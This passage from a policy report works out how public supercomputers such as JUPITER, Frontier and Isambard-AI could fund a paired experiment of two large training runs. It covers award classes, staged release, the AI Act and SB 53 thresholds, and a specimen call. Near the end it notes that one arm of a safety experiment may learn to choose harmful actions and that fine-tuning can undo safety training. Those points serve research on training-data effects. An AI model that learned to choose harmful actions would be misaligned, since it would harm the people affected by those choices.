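The US Department of Energy has a much older system that favours very large jobs. Its INCITE programme allocates up to 60 percent of the time on the department's largest open machines, including Frontier and Aurora. Researchers from any country and field can apply once a year for projects lasting up to three years. A second programme, ALCC, allocates a smaller share in one-year awards for work that serves the department's mission, and the department itself chooses the winners.

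INCITE reviewers ask whether a project needs a machine of this size, and Frontier's scheduler gives priority to jobs that use at least a fifth of the machine. Frontier's GPUs have about 39 percent of a GH200's peak dense 16-bit throughput, so matching 4,096 GH200s would take around 2,600 of its 9,400 nodes. One arm of a paired experiment would therefore qualify as a large job. Public AI calls, by contrast, tend to favor many moderate awards.

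At the same utilisation as Apertus, a pair would need 11 to 17 million node-hours on Frontier. That is 14 to 21 percent of the machine's annual node-hours, and between a quarter and a third of everything INCITE can award there. INCITE awards on Frontier have typically been around a million node-hours or less, so even the programme that most favours big jobs usually provides less than a tenth of what a pair needs. The three-year term helps somewhat, because a project can build up hours over several renewals, but it would still be using the same chips, which are slow for AI training.

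### Where hardware sets the limit and where rules do

Only NAIRR lacks the hardware for the lower target. The other three machines could each complete a pair within a year, but a pair would use so much of Isambard-AI's capacity that it would be disruptive under any allocation rules.

JUPITER has the widest gap between what the machine could do and what its rules allow. The largest published award there is about 1 percent of the machine's yearly supply, while a pair needs around ten times as much. Britain's ceiling is a larger share, 3 percent of Isambard-AI's yearly supply, but that machine is less than a quarter of JUPITER's size.

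The obstacle with larger awards is their purpose. EuroLingua-GPT, OpenEuroLLM, Apertus and EUROPA each obtained roughly enough time for one run at or somewhat below the lower target, and each promised a useful model. None of the sponsors offered a second run to measure the effect of a change made in the first, so a team proposing a pair of runs would have no precedent among these awards for the second.

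At the upper target, by contrast, hardware is the first limit and the rules make little difference. A pair needs 15 to 22 times the Extreme Scale ceiling, and even with no ceilings it would fill all of JUPITER for 10 to 15 months.

The table compares the two kinds of limit for a full pair at the lower target. It uses a typical award for INCITE and the estimate above for the Grand Challenge.

| System or programme | Share of a year's supply a pair needs | Largest award | Share of a pair it covers | What stops the rest |
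|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 38–55% | 1.4 million GPU-hours | 5–8% | Ceiling per project, and a budget of 8 million for the whole call |
| JUPITER, Extreme Scale Access | 9–13% | 2 million GPU-hours | 8–11% | Size of past awards; the general ceiling of 12 million would cover 46–67% |
| EuroHPC machines, Grand Challenge | about 4–5% | about 12.6 million GPU-hours | 48–70% | One winner, led by a company, for one model |
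| Alps, Swiss AI Initiative | 19–28% | 9 million GPU-hours | 34–50% | Other projects and planned releases, with no published ceiling |
| NAIRR, Hopper machines | about 150–220% | 0.2 million A100 hours | about 1% or less | Hardware |
| Frontier, INCITE | 14–21% | about 1 million node-hours | 6–9% | Competition from other large projects |

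## Allocation rules that would fund a pair

A funder could make a lower-target pair possible by changing eight rules, without buying more chips. Most of the changes have precedents in programmes that already share expensive instruments, mainly the US Department of Energy's supercomputers and the Hubble Space Telescope. The changes would also have disadvantages, mostly for the machine's other users.

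### An award class of 20 to 30 million GPU-hours

Almost everywhere, the limit on a single award is too low to fund a pair. Two full runs take 18 to 26 million GPU-hours, and post-training and testing both models can bring the total to 30 million. A funder would need a separate class for awards of that size and would have to set the hours aside in advance, so that a proposal for a pair would not compete with dozens of smaller ones.

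The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) allocates Hubble's observing time this way, counting it in orbits and giving each size of proposal its own share. For the current round, STScI's *HST Proposal Categories* lists about 675 orbits for the largest programmes, up to 675 for medium ones and up to 1,350 for small ones, so the largest get about a quarter of the total. A quarter of JUPITER's annual computing time would be 52 million GPU-hours, more than enough for a pair.

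Most of Hubble's large programmes take 100 to 150 orbits, or 4 to 6 percent of the orbits on offer, while 30 million GPU-hours are 14 percent of JUPITER's GPU-hours in a year. A better match for a request that size is a set of three surveys from 2010 to 2013 that together used about 2,500 orbits. *30 Years of Strategic Director’s Discretionary Time (DDT) Programs* (Reid, 2026) describes how STScI first asked astronomers whether they wanted programmes that big, then issued a separate call and received 39 proposals. One third of the orbits came from the director's reserve.

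Reid argues that such a reserve matters because committees tend towards caution and avoid large, risky programmes. In 1995 the director, Bob Williams, spent 150 orbits on an apparently empty patch of sky, although some eminent scientists had misgivings. The result was the Hubble Deep Field, which changed how astronomers understand early galaxies. (Reid's account appeared in STScI's own newsletter, which is unlikely to dwell on disappointments.)

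According to STScI's *DD Time*, the director may reserve up to 10 percent of Hubble's time. The same share would be 21 million GPU-hours a year on JUPITER, 9 million on Alps and 5 million on Isambard-AI. Only JUPITER's reserve could cover two full runs, provided the team lost little time to failures.

In the United States, the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* bars any project from requesting more than 25 percent of the hours available on a machine, "to ensure equitable distribution". On Frontier the cap came to 5.5 million node-hours, a third to a half of what a pair needs. A similar cap in Europe would not necessarily block a pair. EuroHPC JU and the Gauss Centre each control about 105 million GPU-hours a year on JUPITER. An award of 30 million would exceed a quarter of either share, but each could provide 15 million and stay under the cap.

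INCITE has no fixed ceiling on awards. Its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* anticipates awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours per machine and allows more if applicants justify it. Actual awards stay near that range. One particle physics project on the 2026 list received 2 million node-hours on Aurora and 1 million on Frontier (INCITE, 2026).

The price of the new class is easy to state. On JUPITER, 30 million GPU-hours equal 34 Regular Access awards of the largest size.

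### Both arms as a single award

A funder that trims awards to fit its budget, as NAIRR's committee may, can leave a pair without its control.

Hubble's reviewers generally accept or reject a proposal whole, so STScI tells applicants to request the orbits they actually need. Hubble's rules for joint observations are an even closer precedent. An astronomer who needs both Hubble and the Chandra X-ray telescope can send one proposal to one review, and gets time on both only if the science requires both sets of data, a condition that a pair of training runs also meets. INCITE accepts ensembles (groups of related runs) as a proper use of its machines, so reviewers have a written basis for approving a control run.

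Under this rule, the funder loses some freedom to spread its hours, and applicants may ask for too much if they know nobody can trim the request. So technical reviewers would have to check each estimate against measured training rates. The funder could also keep the right to shorten both arms equally, down to a minimum that the team sets in its proposal.

### A reserved block of nodes

Queues and usage quotas spread a project's hours over the year, but a large run needs thousands of GPUs at once for months. On JUPITER, a block of 8,192 GPUs, split evenly between the two arms, would finish a lower-target pair in 91 days at the running rate or 134 days at the all-in rate.

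American centres already require or favour large jobs. CSET notes that when NAIRR projects could apply for Summit, they had to need at least 20 percent of the machine. INCITE still looks for projects that use around 20 percent or more of a machine's computing power, memory or another main resource. The block on JUPITER would be 34 percent of that machine. However, the American rules cover the size of a job and don't guarantee it nodes for months. Apertus is a better precedent for that, since its training occupied up to 38 percent of the GH200s in Alps.

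For up to four and a half months, everyone else would have two-thirds of JUPITER, and nobody could run a job on the whole machine unless the pair paused. A centre could reduce the disruption by waiting until a machine is due to retire. In 2023 the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) kept Summit running for an extra year and held a special call, SummitPLUS, for large projects that were ready to start (OLCF, 2023). A pair would need 38 to 55 percent of such a year on Isambard-AI. The chips would be old by then and might fail more often, but fewer other projects would want them.

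### A reserve for failures

A pair needs about 8.5 million more GPU-hours at the all-in rate than at the running rate. If an award covers only the running rate, a few bad weeks can end both runs early, but an award at the all-in rate leaves a team that loses little time holding hours that others could have used. The funder could keep the difference in reserve and release it when the logs show that the team has lost time.

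The Department of Energy's ALCC programme takes back a percentage of each project's unused hours in November and again in March, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). This keeps a machine busy, but a pair that started late because of a driver fault would lose hours it still needed.

Centres do hold back time for unexpected needs. OLCF (2021) reports that the director's discretionary programme had 10 percent of Summit's hours and ALCC had 20 percent. In 2020 ALCC allocated 2.3 million node-hours to 21 unforeseen COVID-19 projects. Reserved hours can't go to other large projects, but small jobs that tolerate interruption could use them at short notice.

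### Release of hours in stages

Few reviewers would commit 30 million GPU-hours to an untested idea. According to INCITE, applicants list the node-hours for each milestone, and the programme reviews multi-year awards every year. For a pair, the natural first milestone is to run the ten small pilot pairs, which take 2.6 million GPU-hours and are used to measure σ, the chance variation between runs.

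The funder then needs a pass mark. If the true effect is exactly 2.8σ, the smallest difference that counts as significant for a single pair, chance will push half of all pairs below that line. For an 80 percent probability of detecting the effect, it must be at least:

**(1.96 + 0.84) × √2 × σ ≈ 4σ**

Here 0.84 is the extra margin for the 80 percent. The funder could release the main hours if the small pairs differ by an average of at least 4σ on an outcome the team chose beforehand. The 36-point fall in harmful choices that Tice and colleagues got from good examples would pass if σ were 9 points or less, but the 14-point fall from filtering would pass only if σ were 3.5 points or less.

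This rule has a serious drawback besides the hours it uses. It excludes questions on which small models show no effect because they are too weak, and those questions are the best reason to train a large pair. For these, small pairs could still test the software and measure the noise, while a director or an outside panel decides whether to risk funding the large pair. A cosmology project on the 2026 INCITE list is a precedent for funding one giant run and many small ones together. It received 510,000 node-hours for a flagship simulation of 35 trillion particles and a companion set of 200 smaller simulations.

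### Engineers' time

An allocation would have to include staff time as well as GPU-hours, because the Apertus team could not have fixed Alps's drivers and network without CSCS staff. INCITE assigns scientific and technical support staff to every project it funds. Four full-time engineers for a year would cost £320,000 at the salary assumed for Bristol's staff, or about 3 percent of what a pair costs JUPITER's owners. Finding the engineers may be harder than paying them, because a centre has only a few people who understand its network well enough, and other projects need them too.

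### A published analysis plan

Two models that differ only by chance will still differ significantly on about five out of 100 unrelated tests. A team that can't repeat its pair will be tempted to explain those five differences as real effects. Before the large runs start, it should therefore publish which outcome matters most, how it will measure that outcome and how big a difference would count.

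*Minibatch persistency, eight years later* did something similar on a tiny scale by committing to its comparison of two chips in advance. For Hubble's strategic programmes, working groups of astronomers publish a report on the science goals before the director decides. Writing a plan takes the team a few weeks and somewhat limits its freedom. The team can still publish surprising results but has to label them as exploratory.

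### Open data, logs and results from both arms

If the intervention has no effect, the team has little reason to write the result up, although publishing a null result from a pair this large would save others from repeating it. The NAIRR Pilot's first call required that all results be open and publishable, and asked for short updates after one and three months and a final report. Teams running large Hubble programmes get no period of exclusive access to their data unless they can justify one. After the Deep Field, STScI paid for 14 outside projects to analyse the images.

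A team that has spent two years on a pair would lose its head start by sharing its materials. Copyright may also prevent it from sharing some of the training text, but it could instead publish the scripts that rebuild the text and the order in which the models were trained on it. Releasing the weights (the trained parameter values) is a separate decision because it can change the team's legal position.

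### EU duties above 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the extra duties of such a model's provider, the organisation that puts it on the market. The provider must evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. It must also prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training text. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

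Whether a research team owes any of this depends mainly on what it does with the models. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces the exclusion for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25*, which explains the exclusion, adds that the Act should not otherwise affect research on a model before it is put into service or on the market. A pair whose weights stay with the researchers therefore seems to fall outside the Act, at 10^25 or at 10^26 FLOP. The exclusion would no longer apply if a ministry turned the control model into a chatbot for citizens, and that kind of reuse is a risk because public funders like to see a useful model at the end.

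Releasing the weights probably makes the duties apply again. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list the first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market. In a consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork only if they are below the threshold.

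A university might argue that it isn't a provider, because the Act's definition covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the model is free. The guidelines don't settle this, though in a footnote on a lower threshold the Commission says that models academic groups trained purely for research are unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. That helps the university a little, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

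A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a run will pass the threshold, and it could learn this soon after the team wins its computing hours. The provider can argue at the same time that the model will not be among the most advanced. That should be a strong argument for a run of 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4, but the duties apply while the Commission considers it.

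The team could also stay below the threshold by training on 18 percent less text. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Post-training that uses a tenth as much compute brings the total to 9.2 × 10^24, and a detailed count that came out 7 percent higher would still give 9.9 × 10^24. This avoids the presumption, although the Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk.

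The pair's design also affects how the Commission's rules apply. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pretraining run, so two full runs appear to be two models, each with its own compute total. A run that splits near the end might count as one model. Two branches from Apertus would be the simplest case. Someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, and each branch needs a tenth.

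Alps and Isambard-AI are outside the EU, but a team there that released a model on the EU market would face the same duties and would also have to appoint a representative in the EU. The threshold may change. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

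### California's threshold of 10^26

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at ten times the EU's. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A lower-target run is far below that threshold, but a run of exactly 10^26 operations would exceed it as soon as post-training began.

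According to BillTrack50, developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. No research group earns that much, but some universities do, so a Californian team would need legal advice on whose revenue counts.

California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to update the definitions, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. If the state agreed and kept the revenue test, little would change for most academic teams.

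### Objections to so large an award

The hours for one pair would instead be enough for about 900 to 1,300 training runs like those of Tice and colleagues. The Department of Energy's cap on requests reflects a similar concern for fairness. Applicants compete for time, and for 2026, INCITE (2025) funded 75 of the 143 proposals it received.

For most questions about training text, the objection is right. A funder that has set aside nothing for small pairs should fund those first, because they yield more information per hour and show which effects are worth testing at a larger scale. But a thousand small runs can't show whether an effect holds at 400 times the compute. One large pair every two years would take about 8 percent of JUPITER's hours, which seems a fair share for questions that researchers can't answer with a smaller award.

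A single pair might still prove little, because it gives only one comparison with one recipe, and a surprising difference could come from two unusual runs. The 4σ rule and repeated endings reduce that risk but don't remove it, and a subtle effect would need more pairs than anyone will fund. The pair would be more useful if the team included several independent experiments in it and shared the intermediate checkpoints with other researchers. Astronomers had a similar problem with the Deep Field, which covered one tiny patch of sky, so STScI observed a second field in the south three years later.

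The models themselves could also add to the risks that the experiment is meant to study. The AI Act's presumption above 10^25 FLOP reflects that concern. A public model of this size would add little general ability beyond that of the open models companies have already released. But the arms of an experiment can be more dangerous than ordinary models in specific ways. For example, the control in a test of filtering is trained on the dangerous biology, and one arm in a test of bad examples may learn to choose harmful actions. Safety training would be weak protection after a release, because further training can undo it. The weights should therefore stay on the host machine by default, and outside researchers can apply to test them there.

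A government could also avoid the allocation problem by renting GPUs. At the H100 rental price of late November 2026, 30 million GPU-hours would cost about $88 million. That is far more than the same hours cost JUPITER's owners, but renting would not take computing time from other research. A ministry that has the money but no suitable machine should therefore rent.

Paying an AI developer to run the pair would also bring better methods and an experienced team, and the AI Security Institute's study with Anthropic on corrupted documents shows that such cooperation can work. However, companies guard their training text and recipes, and the pair would be much less valuable if outsiders couldn't inspect or extend it. A contract would have to require publication from both arms, and could perhaps let the developer use an older recipe that it no longer needs to protect.

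### A specimen call for JUPITER

JUPITER is the easiest host because a pair of runs would take the smallest share of its annual GPU-hours. The hypothetical terms below cover two runs of 10^25 FLOP. The full award would be 32.6 million GPU-hours, or 15.5 percent of the annual supply, and would cost the machine's owners about €16 million.

| Stage | Work | GPU-hours | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
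| 1 | Ten small pairs | 2.6 million | Approval of the proposal |
| 2 | First 14 days of both arms | 2.8 million | Difference of at least 4σ in stage 1 |
| 3 | Next 77 days | 15.1 million | At least 0.6 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour in the second week |
| 4 | Up to 43 more days | 8.5 million | Logged failures or slow running |
| 5 | Post-training and testing of both models | 3.6 million | Both arms complete |

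1. **Award.** EuroHPC JU and the Gauss Centre each contribute up to 16.3 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the Gauss Centre offered in its 2025 AI competition. They hold the call every two years and choose one project.
2. **Both arms.** The project trains two models with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens each, with one deliberate difference. The funders may shorten both arms equally, to no less than 12 trillion tokens. They may not cancel one arm and keep the other.
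3. **Small-scale test.** In stage 1 the team trains ten pairs of models with 10 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. If models of that size are too weak to show the effect, an outside panel decides whether stage 2 goes ahead.
4. **Reserved nodes.** Jülich reserves 2,048 nodes, with 8,192 GPUs, for 91 days and gives half to each arm. It may pause the pair for up to ten days in total, which do not count towards the 91, and both arms then stop at the same training step.
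5. **Failures.** The team may draw on stage 4 as its logs show lost time, and unused hours do not expire while the runs continue. If it expects on day 110 that the arms will not finish by day 134, both begin their final phase early, at the same token count. At the average speed of Apertus 1.5, each would end after about 13.6 trillion tokens.
6. **Engineers.** Jülich assigns four engineers to the project for twelve months, starting before stage 2.
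7. **Analysis plan.** Before stage 1 the team publishes its main outcome and the way it will measure it. Before stage 2 it adds the measured σ and the difference that would count as an effect at full size.
8. **Publication.** Within six months of the end of the runs, the team publishes its code, its logs, the order of the training text and every test result from both arms, whatever they show. Where it cannot share the text, it publishes the scripts that rebuild it.
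9. **Weights.** With post-training, each model takes about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. The weights stay on JUPITER, where other researchers may apply to test them. A team that wants to release them says so in its proposal, names the legal provider and notifies the European Commission within two weeks of the award.
10. **Stopping.** If the project fails the test for stage 2 or stage 3, the remaining hours return to the two funders in equal parts. The team still publishes everything it has.
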